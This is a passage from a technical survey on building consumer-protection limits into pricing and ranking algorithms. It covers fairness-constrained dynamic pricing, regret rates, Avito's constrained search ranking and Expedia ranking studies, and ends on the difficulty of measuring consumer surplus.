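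Another option is to design the policy so that it can only produce permitted prices. *Learning to Price Electricity for Optimal Demand Response* (Shang, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2026) does this for hourly electricity prices. Its neural network assigns weights to a set of permitted price schedules, and customers are charged the weighted average. This average is always permitted because the set of permitted schedules is convex. The limit is meant to benefit the grid. In the paper's model, doubling every hourly price would double households' bills without changing when they use power.

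The method would work for a price-dispersion cap, because if two price lists each keep the difference between prices within 2 dollars, so does any average of them. The method can fail for a surplus floor, because averaging two price lists can lower surplus. Suppose the running example has two groups of equal size. Charging one group 0 and the other 1 gives an average surplus of 0.25, whichever group gets the low price. The average of those two price lists charges everyone 0.5, and the average surplus falls to 0.125.

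Many customers can also suffer harm that isn't visible in any single price, such as a high total bill. During Winter Storm Uri in February 2021, wholesale electricity prices in Texas stayed at their cap of 9,000 dollars per megawatt-hour for over 72 hours, and some households faced bills above 10,000 dollars. A limit on *conditional value at risk* (CVaR) can target such cases because it caps the average harm in the worst 5 percent of outcomes, or another share the regulator chooses. It works better for bills than for consumer surplus. In the running example, half of the customers don't buy, so the worst 5 percent have zero surplus at almost any price.

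A tail limit is harder to learn than a limit on the average. Only one observation in twenty falls in the worst 5 percent, so the software needs far more data for an equally precise estimate. It also has to track more information, because what a household has already paid affects whether a 200-dollar charge puts it in the tail. Rawat notes that an exact solution therefore needs a larger state. He also notes that Hau and colleagues showed in 2023 that popular shortcuts give worse policies.

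Guarding against the worst outcomes doesn't always lower the average return much. In a study of risk to a shop rather than to its customers, Rawat trained a system to manage inventory under occasional surges in demand and compared two ways of using what it had learned. When the system chose orders to do well in the worst 5 percent of cases, the average return in those cases improved from −57.5 to −55.3, and the overall average did not fall. However, an exact solution did better on both measures, so errors in learning mattered more here than the attention to risk.

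### Experiments with prices

An early attempt to build fairness into a pricing system came from the data-analytics arm of the bank BBVA. Maestre, Duque and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning for Fair Dynamic Pricing*, used *Jain's index*, which network engineers use to measure how evenly a resource is shared. For n groups with average prices g₁ to g_n, it is

*J = (Σg)² / (n Σg²).*

Jain's fairness index equals 1 if all groups pay the same and 1/n if one of n groups pays everything. Maestre and colleagues applied it to each group's discount from the highest allowed price, so that low, equal prices would score best.

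One simulation had four groups of customers. The first accepted fairly high prices, the second only low ones, the third was more likely to buy at higher prices, and the fourth ignored price. The reward had one term that peaked at a target price and another that peaked at a target level of fairness.

| Reward | Fairness | Offers rejected | Expected revenue | Average prices, groups 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
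| Price only | 0.62 | 10% | 2,485 | 5.8, 2.0, 9.5, 9.8 |
| Price and fairness, target 0.75 | 0.76 | 11% | 2,249 | 5.5, 2.1, 8.5, 6.6 |
| Price and fairness, target 0.90 | 0.88 | 11% | 2,031 | 5.6, 2.0, 6.6, 6.8 |
| Fairness only | 0.99 | 25% | 995 | 2.7, 2.9, 2.6, 2.7 |
| None (random prices) | 0.97 | 31% | 1,179 | 5.4, 5.5, 5.4, 5.5 |

A fairness target of 0.90 reduced revenue by 18 percent. The two groups that had been paying the most paid about 30 percent less, and nobody paid noticeably more. But the target is not a constraint, since the system reached only 0.88 and the reward would have penalized it equally for overshooting. Random prices scored 0.97, so a high score doesn't show that a pricing policy is sensible. The effect on consumer surplus can't be measured from this experiment, because its customers become more likely to buy as the price rises, which no set of valuations would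 produce.

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 appear to involve reinforcement-learning systems that set prices under a limit that protects consumers. In 2024, *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* described research on safe reinforcement learning in electricity markets as limited. Related work often limits something other than price. In ride-hailing, *HCRide* (2025) tries to even out passengers' waiting times across a city. It did so better than a Lagrangian method trained with the same fairness reward, and the paper attributes this to the Lagrangian method's weaker exploration. *ClauseLens* (2025) prices reinsurance under a CVaR constraint, but the buyers are insurance companies.

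*Balancing Profit and Fairness in Risk-Based Pricing Markets* (Thibodeau, Nekoei and colleagues, 2025) trains the regulator instead of the seller, for health insurance and consumer credit. The simulated firms maximize profit and pay a tax that depends on how evenly they serve customers with high, middle and low incomes. The regulator learns tax rates that maximize the firms' average after-tax profit multiplied by a fairness score. The score is lower when the share of customers who opt out of the market differs more between income groups.

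In the credit market, the learned tax raised fairness from 0.66 to 0.77 and left profits almost unchanged, but the share of people who opted out rose from 17.3 to 21.8 percent. Opt-outs fell among people with low incomes and rose among those with middle and high incomes. A simple tax that fell steadily as fairness rose increased fairness only to 0.71 and cut profits by an eighth, but it lowered the opt-out rate to 15.9 percent. In the insurance market, both taxes raised fairness from 0.82 to about 0.90 and reduced opt-outs slightly.

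Thibodeau and colleagues call the outcome a win-win, but their credit results cast doubt on that. The regulator's objective doesn't include consumer surplus, and a gap between groups can close because everyone does worse. In their simulation, a cartel of lenders was fairer by this measure than competing lenders, even though nearly 40 percent of people opted out. They acknowledge this weakness and suggest measuring differences in consumer surplus instead, but equalizing surplus wouldn't prevent it from falling for everyone either.

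If each of n firms keeps its own gap between groups within ε, the gap in opt-out rates across the market provably can't exceed nε. The guarantee weakens as firms are added. With five lenders, a limit of 5 percentage points each would still allow a market-wide gap of 25 points.

The electricity simulation of Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues comes closest to protecting individual consumers from extreme outcomes. The utility's reward includes its revenue and penalties for consumers' costs, strain on the grid and the CVaR of household bills. In tests with 50 buildings, the learned policy lowered the average of the worst 5 percent of bills by 18 to 24 percent compared with paying no credits. Some of that would have happened without the CVaR term, because credits reduce bills directly and the reward already penalizes consumers' costs. The penalty weights are fixed, so the utility has no limit to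 meet. Since the simulated households pay a fixed 15 cents per kilowatt-hour before credits, their worst bills come from heavy use, not from price spikes like those during Uri.

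## What does it cost to respect a fairness limit while demand is still being learned?

A seller launching a new product has too little data to simulate demand, so it has to charge real customers different prices and see who buys. A fairness limit makes this harder because it restricts which prices the seller may try on which customers.

Finding the best price takes many customers even without a fairness limit. In the running example, a price of 0.5 earns 0.25 per customer and a price of 0.6 earns 0.24. Purchases are so noisy that the seller would need about 6,000 customers at each price before the difference in revenue reached twice its standard error. Distinguishing 0.5 from 0.55 would take about 88,000 customers at each price, because the difference in revenue is only a quarter as large. In general, after n customers, a seller that knows nothing about the shape of demand can locate its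 best price to within an amount proportional to n^(−1/4). An unconstrained seller loses little revenue from this imprecision, because revenue is flat near its best price.

### What regret counts

*Regret* is the revenue a seller loses over T selling periods compared with the best policy that knows demand and obeys the same limit, so it leaves out the cost of the limit itself. In one of Chen and Lyu's test markets, one customer from each of two groups arrives every period. At price p, they buy with probabilities 0.6 − p/10 and 0.8 − p/10, and the product costs nothing to make. The seller's best prices are 3 and 4, which earn 2.5 per period. If the seller must halve the price gap, the best prices are 3.25 and 3.75, which earn 2.4875 per period, and regret is measured against that amount.

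If regret over T periods is of order √T, quadrupling the number of periods only doubles it, so the seller's average loss per period shrinks toward zero. If regret is of order T, the average loss per period stays roughly constant.

Regret also doesn't measure the effect on customers. Suppose the seller in the running example tests prices of 0.2 and 0.8 equally often. Its average revenue falls from 0.25 to 0.16, but average consumer surplus rises from 0.125 to 0.17. Customers as a whole gain half of what the seller loses, although those who arrive when the price is 0.8 are worse off.

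### Must the limit hold from the first day?

A seller can obey a limit on prices in every period because it chooses the prices, but it can't guarantee demand fairness in every period because at first it doesn't know what share of each group will buy at any price. For such measures, Chen and Lyu replace the strict limit with a penalty for any gap beyond the permitted one, and add that penalty to the seller's regret.

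A looser kind of limit applies only to the long-run total. *Online Decision Making with Fairness over Time* (2022) studies such limits for decisions in general. Its algorithm tracks past imbalances with multipliers, much as dual ascent does, and favours decisions that correct them. The imbalance eventually disappears, with a small loss of reward. With prices, though, the correction may not reach the people who were overcharged. If a shop overcharges women in January and undercharges them in June, the yearly averages match, but a woman who bought only in January gets nothing back.

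### Searching for the permitted gap

Chen and Lyu (*Operations Research*, 2026) focus on price fairness that must hold in every period. As before, a fairness level of α permits a price gap of up to 1−α times the gap between the groups' unconstrained best prices. (The paper writes 1−α as λ, but here λ is the multiplier.) The seller doesn't know those best prices, so it doesn't know how large a price gap is allowed.

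The algorithm charges both groups the same price until it has estimated the fairness limit, because a price gap of zero is always permitted.

1. For one group, start with the whole range of possible prices. Test the prices one third and two thirds of the way along it, charging both groups the same price each time. Discard the third of the range beyond the less profitable test price, and repeat until the range is narrower than 4T^(−1/5). Its midpoint is the estimate of that group's best price. Do the same for the other group.
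2. Take the difference between the two estimates and subtract 8T^(−1/5) as a safety margin, because each estimate could be off by half of that. Multiply the result by 1−α to get a gap that is almost certainly permitted.
3. Lay out an evenly spaced grid of average prices. At each one, charge one group half the permitted gap less and the other half the permitted gap more, and record the revenue.
4. Charge the most profitable pair for the rest of the season.

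The third step tests only pairs of prices that use the full permitted gap, because Chen and Lyu prove that the most profitable fair prices always do. This keeps the search short.

Their algorithm's regret is of order T^(4/5), ignoring logarithmic factors, but the tests in the proof are impractically long. For the running example's demand curve and a million periods, the formula gives a test of about 5.4 million periods at the first price alone. The simulations presumably used much shorter tests.

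Those simulations covered 100,000 to a million periods, with each setting repeated 1,000 times. For exponential demand, regret grew at about the predicted rate or slightly more slowly. Chen and Lyu also tested two standard learning methods that charged both groups the same price. The regret of those methods grew almost in proportion to T when the limit was loose. It had to, because if half of the gap may remain, the best single price in this market earns 4.4 percent less than the best fair pair, however long the seller spends finding it. The version with a penalty for unequal demand gave similar results. None of the tests used real data.

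### Why a partial limit is hard to learn

An error in the permitted gap between prices costs far more than an error in their general level. In the market with best prices of 3 and 4, suppose the seller underestimates the gap between them by 0.02 and so keeps its own prices 0.49 apart instead of 0.50. It loses about 0.0005 per period. If it instead sets both prices 0.01 too high, it loses 0.00002, because revenue is flat around the best average price. The limit already keeps the gap below its most profitable size, so narrowing it further reduces revenue in proportion to the error.

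Learning the gap also costs the seller money. The seller has to charge the first group prices near 3 to find out that 3 is that group's best price, but the fair price is 3.25. At a price of 3, the seller can charge the second group at most 3.5, and the pair earns 0.0125 less than the best fair pair. An unconstrained seller loses less as its test prices get closer to its best price, but this seller keeps losing money whenever it tests prices near 3.

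If an algorithm spends n of its T periods testing prices, it loses an amount of order n during those tests. The error in its estimate is then of order n^(−1/4), and the remaining periods together lose about T times that error. The total loss, or regret, is smallest when n is of order T^(4/5), which makes the regret of order T^(4/5) as well.

Chen and Lyu prove that no other algorithm can do better in the worst case. They construct two markets that differ only in the first group's demand at low prices. The difference is of order h, and it shifts the group's best price by an amount of order √h. Telling the markets apart takes about 1/h² offers at low prices, each of which loses revenue, while an algorithm that confuses them loses about √h in every period. Over T periods, the two losses are equal when h is T^(−2/5), and each is then T^(4/5). With a million periods and ignoring constants, the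 group's best prices in the two markets would be 1 and 1.016, and it would take about 63,000 low-price offers to tell which market is the real one.

The proof covers only limits that close part of the price gap. If both groups must pay the same price, or if there is no limit, some methods achieve regret of order √T. A seller can therefore learn demand more easily under a complete ban on price differences than under a rule requiring it to halve the gap, even though it earns less revenue under the ban once it knows demand.

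Stating the limit as a fixed amount also helps. For a fixed permitted gap, such as $2, Chen and Lyu describe a simple method with regret of order T^(2/3) and suggest that a better one might reach √T. They still prefer a relative limit because, like a ratio cap, it suits products at any price level. But an outsider can't check a relative limit from prices alone, because it depends on the gap the seller would have chosen without a limit, and a seller could exaggerate that gap to be allowed a larger one.

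### When prices may follow valuations

*Utility Fairness in Contextual Dynamic Pricing with Demand Learning* (Chen, Simchi-Levi and Wang, 2023) studies a seller that knows the general form of demand, so it has only a few numbers to estimate. The seller calculates a baseline utility for each customer, a weighted sum of her characteristics that measures how much she wants the product before considering its price. Under *utility fairness*, the prices offered to two customers may differ by at most δ times the difference in their baseline utility. Customers who want the product equally must therefore get the same price, even if their characteristics differ, but those who want it more may be charged more.

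Suppose that u is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5 and that customers buy with probability u−p. The seller's best price is u/2. If the limit removes half of that slope, the seller loses 1.9 percent of its revenue, and if everyone must pay the same price, it loses 7.7 percent. For linear demand, the share of revenue lost is

*α² × Var(u) / E[u²],*

where α is the share of the slope that the limit removes. This is the paper's formula with one correction. The paper puts the unconstrained price at u, where nobody would buy, instead of u/2.

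When demand is linear and the limit binds, the best price is a linear function of u. If the seller always charges that price, customers who want the product more always see higher prices, so the seller can't use sales data to separate the effect of wanting the product more from the effect of the price. This problem is called *collinearity*. To learn demand, the seller has to depart from its best prices.

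Of T customers, the algorithm charges each of the first T^(2/3) either the lowest or the highest allowed price, chosen by coin toss. It then estimates demand and tries about T^(1/3) parallel price lines, with a slope slightly gentler than the limit allows in case the estimate is wrong. It favours lines that have earned the most so far or that it has seldom tried. With a million customers, there are 10,000 coin tosses and about 100 lines. Chen and colleagues prove that every policy the algorithm uses respects the limit with a probability that approaches 1 very quickly as T grows, and that its regret is of order T^(2/3), the best possible order.

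In simulations with between about 1,000 and a million customers, regret (the total revenue lost) grew roughly as T^0.72, where T is the number of customers. The share of revenue lost fell to about a seventh of its initial level over that range. The simulations used invented demand curves, with 20 runs for each setting.

### When customers can disguise their group

Price differences also give customers a reason to lie. *Fairness-aware Contextual Dynamic Pricing with Strategic Buyers* (Liu and Sun, 2025) mentions minority homeowners who asked friends from the majority group to pose as the owners during a property appraisal. In the paper's model, the seller sees only the group that a buyer reports. A buyer in the group charged more can pose as a member of the other group at a known cost, and does so if she expects the price difference to exceed that cost.

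The seller can therefore use a fairness limit to remove buyers' incentive to lie about their group. It first charges random prices that don't depend on the group, so nobody has a reason to lie. After about √T buyers, it estimates a linear demand curve for each group and sets prices that differ by at most a fixed amount, slightly less than the cost of faking group membership. Buyers estimate the price difference between groups from published data on past sales. If their estimates become accurate quickly enough, the seller's regret is of order √T, which Liu and Sun prove is the best possible.

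If buyers never learn how small the difference is and always disguise themselves, regret can grow in proportion to T. Part of that loss is a discount to the group the seller would otherwise charge more, so it isn't all a loss to society. But the buyers spend more on the disguise than they save on the price.

Liu and Sun tested the method on 480,776 American mortgages from 2022, with the interest rate as the price and the loan amount as demand. Among borrowers matched on income, debt and other characteristics, non-White borrowers paid on average 0.013 percentage points more than White borrowers. They then fitted a demand curve to the data and simulated 10,000 borrowers, with permitted differences of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 points. Average regret was 30.71 percent lower than in a benchmark where disadvantaged borrowers always disguised themselves.

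The benchmark differs in what borrowers know, so the 30.71 percent measures how much the seller gains when borrowers realize that disguising themselves doesn't benefit them. It isn't evidence that the limit would narrow the racial gap in real mortgages, where the average difference was already below the tightest limit. The demand curve explains about 96 percent of the variation in loan amounts, but that is less informative than it looks because its inputs include the property's value and the loan-to-value ratio, which together almost determine the loan amount.

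### Why the three rates differ

Over a million periods, ignoring constants, the three rates are about 63,000, 10,000 and 1,000. In each case, the seller chooses how many periods to use for testing and then incurs losses from the remaining error.

| Setting | Error after n tests | Later loss per period | Total loss | Best achievable order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap limited to a share of an unknown gap, unknown form of demand | n^(−1/4) | proportional to the error | n + T/n^(1/4) | T^(4/5) |
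| Utility fairness, known form of demand | n^(−1/2) | proportional to the error | n + T/n^(1/2) | T^(2/3) |
| Fixed gap, linear demand, buyers who may disguise their group | n^(−1/2) | proportional to the error squared | n + T/n | √T |

A seller that knows the form of demand reduces its error faster, and one that knows the limit exactly loses less revenue to the error that remains, because that error then affects only the level of prices, and small changes in that level barely change revenue. The third seller has both advantages, so its low regret doesn't mean that dishonest customers make fairness easier. Its low regret also depends on those customers learning quickly. The figures aren't amounts of money, and they leave out constants that could reverse the order for any real seller.

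### Customers who arrive on the wrong day

During their tests, all three algorithms vary prices over time rather than between groups. In the mortgage simulation, the first 2,000 of the 10,000 borrowers get a random interest rate between 0 and 7 percent. Two identical borrowers who apply on consecutive days could pay very different rates without breaking the fairness limit, which applies only to prices offered at the same moment.

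*Dynamic Pricing with Fairness Constraints* (Cohen, Miao and Wang, 2025) combines a fairness limit between groups with *time fairness*, which requires each group's prices to stay similar over time. The limits are fixed amounts, and the seller knows the general form of demand. According to Liu and Sun, regret is again of order √T, apart from logarithmic factors.

Steadier prices need not make learning much more expensive, as the running example suggests. Suppose the seller knows that demand is a straight line and wants to measure its slope. If it can test only 0.45 and 0.55 instead of 0.2 and 0.8, it needs about 56 times as many customers for the same precision. But each test costs 0.0025 in revenue instead of 0.09, so the total cost of testing rises by only about half. The limit mainly slows learning, which matters more to a promoter with one concert to sell than to a shop that sells the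 same product for years.

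## How are such limits applied to rankings and recommendations?

Many platforms don't set the prices of the products they list. A hotel chooses its own room rate, and a booking site such as Expedia chooses where the hotel appears in the search results. Putting more expensive hotels first, as in price steering, can harm buyers because looking through a list takes time. Suppose a traveller would pay up to 150 dollars for either of two equally good hotels. The first on the list costs 140 dollars, and the other, further down, costs 110. If she stops at the first, she gains 10 dollars instead of 40. The site may have a reason to put the more expensive hotel first, since it often earns a commission on the price and may also sell the top positions to advertisers. A list can also expose buyers to more risk, for example by starting with sellers who are more likely to commit fraud.

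Expedia once showed some visitors hotels in random order, which separates the effect of a hotel's position from the effect of its quality. Ursu (2018) used this experiment in *The Power of Rankings* and found that position affects whether people click on a hotel, but not whether they book it after clicking.

### Choosing an order within a limit

To constrain a ranking, a platform first estimates the share of buyers w_j who look at position j. It also estimates the revenue r it expects each time a buyer looks at an item, and the item's relevance q to the search. It then chooses the order that solves

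*maximize Σ w_j r_j, subject to Σ w_j q_j ≥ Q,*

where r_j and q_j belong to the item in position j and Q is the lowest acceptable relevance. A limit on fraud risk has the same form, with a maximum instead of a minimum.

Suppose that every buyer looks at the first position in a ranking, 60 percent look at the second and 30 percent look at the third. Item A is a promoted listing with a relevance of 0.4. Each look at it earns the platform 5 cents and gives buyers an average surplus of 2 cents. Item B is a bargain with a relevance of 0.6, and each look earns the platform 3 cents and gives buyers an average of 6 cents. Item C matches the search exactly and has a relevance of 0.9, but it costs almost as much as it is worth to buyers. Each look at it earns the platform 1 cent and gives buyers an average of 3 cents.

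| Order | Revenue | Relevance | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 7.1 | 1.03 | 6.5 |
| A, C, B | 6.5 | 1.12 | 5.6 |
| B, A, C (current order) | 6.3 | 1.11 | 8.1 |
| B, C, A | 5.1 | 1.26 | 8.4 |
| C, A, B | 4.9 | 1.32 | 6.0 |
| C, B, A | 4.3 | 1.38 | 7.2 |

Without a limit, the platform would choose the order A, B, C. If relevance must not fall below its current level of 1.11, the platform's best order is A, C, B, which earns 3 percent more than the current order. Relevance rises slightly, but the least relevant item, A, now comes first, and consumer surplus falls by 31 percent.

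The platform could add a second limit requiring the first item to have a relevance of at least 0.6. Only orders starting with B or C would then qualify, and the current order would be the most profitable of those. In this example the extra limit also protects consumer surplus, but only because item A happens to be both irrelevant and a poor deal.

### The experiment at Avito

Avito, a Russian classified-ads platform, has tested a system of this kind. *Fast and Feasible* (Shirokovskikh, Soboleva and colleagues, 2026) describes how it reorders search results to earn more from sellers who pay for promotion. Choosing the order is an *integer linear program* with one yes-or-no variable for each pairing of a listing with a position, so a page of 50 listings has 2,500 variables and about 3 × 10⁶⁴ possible orders.

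The program has seven constraints. Two concern relevance, and one of these uses relevance as predicted by a machine-learning model. Four concern marketplace quality: fraud, sellers with a low reputation, the presence of private sellers, and listings whose sellers paid for promotion in advance. The last applies the predicted-relevance measure only to the top five listings.

That last constraint matters because Avito's formula assumes that attention falls by only 3 percent from each position to the next. The fiftieth listing counts 22 percent as much as the first, so the top five carry only 18 percent of the total weight. Without a separate limit, the system could fill the top with irrelevant listings and make up for it lower down. The system has no such limit for fraud, so a riskier listing could still move to the top if enough safer ones moved up elsewhere. A limit on the first few items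 would matter even more for a conversational assistant, because a short answer has no lower positions that could offset a bad first suggestion. *Impact of Rankings and Personalized Recommendations in Marketplaces* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2025) describes one such assistant, Amazon's Rufus, which answers open-ended questions with personalized suggestions.

An exact solver took an average of at least 0.6 seconds for a page of 50 listings, and Avito allows 0.05 seconds. Shirokovskikh and colleagues therefore built a faster method that starts from the current order and swaps neighbouring listings:

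1. If the order meets every limit, pick a pair in which the lower listing would earn more than the one above it, and swap them. Pairs with a larger difference in revenue are more likely to be picked.
2. If the order breaks a limit, pick one of the broken limits at random and swap a pair that improves it. If no swap would help, move the best listing by that measure to the top.
3. After 750 steps, use the most profitable order found that met every limit.

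Each limit is set at the current order's level, so the current order always meets every limit. The method therefore never has to show a page that breaks one.

On 27,000 logged searches, the exact solver would have raised expected revenue by 4.1 percent. The swapping method would have raised it by 2.6 percent, or 63 percent of that gain, and a standard genetic algorithm with the same time limit by 0.4 percent. Avito then ran the swapping method for 14 days on 35 percent of its search traffic, about 56 million searches. Revenue from pay-per-click promotion rose by 2.0 ± 0.4 percent.

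The gain ranged from 0.8 percent for furniture, which is within the margin of error, to 6.0 percent for home and garden products. Eight of the ten categories listed gained more than the overall 2.0 percent, so either low-gain categories such as furniture bring in a large part of Avito's revenue, or the unlisted categories, about 8 percent of searches, did much worse.

None of the seven constraints measures consumer surplus. A listing can match the search and come from a reputable seller, yet cost more than a similar one further down the results. The live test's published results cover only revenue, so they don't show whether buyers purchased more, complained more or encountered more fraud. The limits hold for the system's predictions of relevance and risk, but that doesn't establish that buyers were no worse off.

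The constraints also don't require any improvement on the old ranking, whatever its level of fraud. Avito therefore gives up little revenue, because it can keep any it finds without lowering its own scores.

Avito applies the limits to each search separately, so it can't offset a bad page for one buyer with a good page for another. *Building Healthy Recommendation Sequences for Everyone* (Singh et al., 2020) had earlier presented a recommender that limits the worst-affected users' exposure to harmful content, much like the tail constraints on household bills.

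### Rankings designed for consumer surplus

Putting the best products first doesn't necessarily give consumers the most surplus. *Online Search and Product Rankings* (Compiani, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) gives each product a search index, which reflects how readily it attracts a buyer's attention, and a utility index, which measures what she gets from buying it. A better position raises only the search index. The buyer looks at products in descending order of search index and stops when the best one she has found has a higher utility than the next product's search index.

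Suppose a famous hotel has a search index of 100 and a utility of 70, while an unknown one has a search index of 50 and a utility of 90. The buyer looks at the famous hotel first, finds that its utility exceeds the other's index of 50, and books it. If the top position adds 30 to a hotel's search index, giving it to the famous hotel doesn't change the booking, but giving it to the unknown hotel raises that hotel's index to 80. Because 80 is more than 70, the buyer then looks at both and books the unknown one.

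Compiani and colleagues call such products "diamonds in the rough". Derakhshan and colleagues (2022), in *Product Ranking on Online Platforms*, use a different model, in which buyers first scan the list and then choose among the products they have considered. They also find that ranking by utility isn't always best for consumers.

A platform that maximizes revenue favours products with high margins. If buyers were certain to purchase something, the platform would show them only the product that earned it the most. Since buyers can leave without purchasing, it has to include products they want.

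Compiani and colleagues estimated their model from Expedia visitors who saw hotels in random order. Compared with Expedia's own ranking, a ranking designed for consumer surplus would have given consumers 78 cents more per visitor and Expedia 14 cents more revenue. Ranking hotels by utility would have added only about 60 cents for consumers and 2 cents for Expedia. Since 3 to 4 percent of visitors book, 78 cents per visitor is roughly 20 to 23 dollars per booking. The published version, *Online Search and Optimal Product Rankings* (Compiani, Lewis and colleagues, 2024), also finds that both consumers and Expedia gain. Some of the advantage over Expedia's ranking may come from the test itself, because the researchers used the same demand model to design and evaluate the new ranking, while Expedia built its ranking without that model.

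Greminger (2022), in *Trade-Offs Between Ranking Objectives*, uses the same Expedia data, from 2012 and 2013, but a different model of search. Buyers at first see only the top of the list and discover other hotels as they scroll. The current version of the paper, from March 2026, compares three rankings with a random order:

| Ranking | Revenue | Bookings | Average price paid | Consumer surplus per booking |
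|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expedia's own | +1.4% | +1.8% | −0.4% | +$2.15 |
| Designed for consumers | +5.9% | +12.1% | −5.5% | +$12.20 |
| Designed for revenue | +10.5% | +9.8% | +0.7% | +$9.30 |

The surplus figures also subtract the effort of searching. In this model, a platform that maximized revenue effectively would already meet a floor set at the current level of consumer surplus. Even a floor at the highest level in the table would cost it only about 4 percent of the revenue it could otherwise earn. Raising revenue and raising consumer surplus largely align because people book more, and the platform earns more commissions, when the hotels they want are easier to find. Greminger also finds that cheaper hotels gain more bookings from a better position, which discourages the platform from filling the top of the list with expensive ones.

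Earlier models fitted to the same data imply a much sharper conflict between revenue and consumer welfare. According to Greminger, the published paper by Compiani and colleagues finds that maximizing revenue substantially lowers consumer surplus. Ursu found that ranking hotels by utility would reduce revenue in three of the four destinations she studied. Both models assume that buyers know about every hotel from the start and that hotels further down the list take more effort to inspect. Such a model underestimates how much bookings fall from the top of the list to the bottom. Greminger's model reproduces that fall but fits clicks less well.

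The evidence on bookings therefore suggests that the conflict is mild, at least for a site that earns its revenue from commissions. Greminger leaves out revenue from sponsored positions, which Avito's system maximizes. A platform paid per click can profit from a prominent listing even if nobody buys the item.

Some retailers appear to give weight to consumers' interests even when no rule requires it. Donnelly, Kanodia and Morozov (2023), in *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings*, studied a large randomized experiment in which an online retailer replaced a bestseller list with personalized rankings. Customers searched more and bought more. The researchers inferred the algorithm's objectives from its rankings and found that it put some weight on profitability, but personalization still raised consumer surplus substantially. They suggest that a retailer may do this to keep its customers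 and grow in the long run. That incentive is probably weaker for a platform whose customers have no alternative.

### Sellers change their prices in response

The Expedia comparisons keep hotel prices fixed, but in practice sellers adjust theirs because a ranking rule favors some prices over others. The comparisons therefore miss how those adjustments affect consumers. Eisfeld finds that Expedia ranks hotels lower when they charge more. In her simulations, this lowers prices by an average of 1.89 euros compared with a random order, which benefits consumers and reduces hotels' profits.

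It can also miss harm. Kaye finds that personalized hotel recommendations raise consumer surplus if prices don't adjust. But *Personalization, Consumer Search, and Algorithmic Pricing* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows that ranking products by each buyer's preferences may lead pricing algorithms to charge more. A seller gains less visibility from a price cut when the ranking depends mostly on taste.

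Scarcity also affects who benefits from better recommendations. Besbes and colleagues model a large market in which recommendations help buyers find items that suit them. When sellers can set prices and there are at least as many buyers as items, better recommendations let sellers raise prices and take essentially all of the added value. When items outnumber buyers, competition keeps prices down and buyers keep the gain. Better recommendations could therefore benefit people looking for a hotel in the low season but not during a festival.

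*The Limits of Search Algorithms* (Chen, Huang and Lian, 2025) calculates how far a ranking rule can move prices. In its model, two sellers have no costs, and each buyer's valuations of the two products are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. Buyers see both prices, inspect the first product for free, and can pay a search cost to inspect the second.

The platform announces a target price for each seller and always ranks second any seller that departs from its target. Chen and colleagues prove that if a ranking rule leads sellers to settle on particular prices, a rule of this form can produce the same prices. Solving their model with a search cost of 0.045 gives these results:

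| Ranking rule | Price of both products | Sellers' combined profit | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best target for consumers | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Random order, whatever the prices | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Best target for sellers | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.12 |

In all three cases, a buyer sees two products at the same price in random order. The rules differ only in what happens to a seller that changes its price. An auditor who examined the lists at current prices would therefore find no steering under any of the rules, although consumers gain more than three times as much under the first as under the last.

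If the platform earns a percentage of sales revenue, it prefers the rule that leads to high prices. With higher search costs, its best rule sets different prices for the two sellers and puts the more expensive one first more often. A fixed fee per sale would give the platform a reason to choose low prices instead, because they produce the most sales.

### When rewarding low prices makes products dearer

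Li, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Platform Recommendation and Competition in Search Markets*, show that ranking cheaper products higher can raise every price. In their model, sellers differ in quality, and buyers keep searching only if they expect to find something better. The ranking gives each seller a direct reason to charge less. But it also makes better, more expensive products harder to find, so buyers have less to gain from searching and accept offers they would otherwise have rejected. This lets sellers charge more, which can outweigh the direct incentive to cut prices.

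The reversal requires products that differ greatly in quality. One version of the model has two types of product, with acceptance rates that add up to 100 percent. In that version, the reversal occurs only if buyers accept the better type more than about 92 percent of the times they look at it, and the other type less than about 8 percent. If all products have the same quality, a reward for low prices lowers prices and benefits consumers. The result therefore gives little reason to expect price rewards to backfire outside markets with very uneven quality.

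Rewarding quality works better in the model. If sellers have the same costs and differ only in quality and in how they advertise, giving quality more weight never raises prices or lowers consumer surplus, as long as the market has a single equilibrium. The average price paid can still rise, because more buyers choose the better, more expensive product. A limit on the average price paid could therefore block a change that lowered the price of every product.

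Promoting a product that benefits buyers can harm consumers if sellers change their advertising in response. In an example from Li and colleagues, the platform promotes the type of product that initially gives buyers the most benefit per look. If sellers keep their advertising fixed, consumers gain 0.0010 per buyer. If sellers adjust it, another valuable type of product advertises less, a worse type becomes more visible, and consumers lose 0.00006. Both amounts are tiny. But in the second case the share of looks that end in a purchase rises by 2.8 percentage points, so a platform that judged the change by its conversion rate would count it as an improvement.

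Li and colleagues also let the platform choose its own rule. The platform earns commissions and advertising fees, and may also place any weight on consumer surplus. The two types of seller have equal costs but different quality. If the rule rewards both quality and low prices, the platform can always earn more without reducing consumer surplus. It weakens the reward for low prices, so sellers charge more, and adjusts the reward for quality so that more buyers get the better product. For buyers, the better matches offset the higher prices. The platform's best rule therefore never rewards both quality and low prices, whatever weight it places on consumer surplus.

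A surplus floor would not prevent this adjustment, because consumer surplus stays the same while prices rise. A price limit could prevent it, but would also stop buyers from getting the better matches.

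## Can a system measure consumer welfare well enough to be constrained by it?

A seller can keep consumer surplus above a floor only if it can calculate that surplus. The earlier examples assumed that the seller knew the whole demand curve, but in practice it mostly sees who bought. If someone buys a concert ticket for $50, the seller learns that she values it at at least $50, but her surplus could be $1 or $500.

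To estimate consumer surplus, the seller has to work out how many of its customers would also have bought at higher prices. Suppose the seller in the running example has only ever charged 0.4, when 60 percent of customers bought, and 0.5, when 50 percent did. If those who bought at 0.5 value the product at barely more than that, consumer surplus at a price of 0.4 is about 0.05. If they all value it at 1, surplus at that price is about 0.30.

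Trying more prices helps less than expected. The table compares the running example's straight demand line with a logit curve, an S-shaped curve common in demand models. Both pass through the same points at 0.4 and 0.5.

| Price | Share who buy, straight line | Share who buy, logit curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 70% | 69% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.7 | 30% | 31% |
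| 0.8 | 20% | 23% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 12% |

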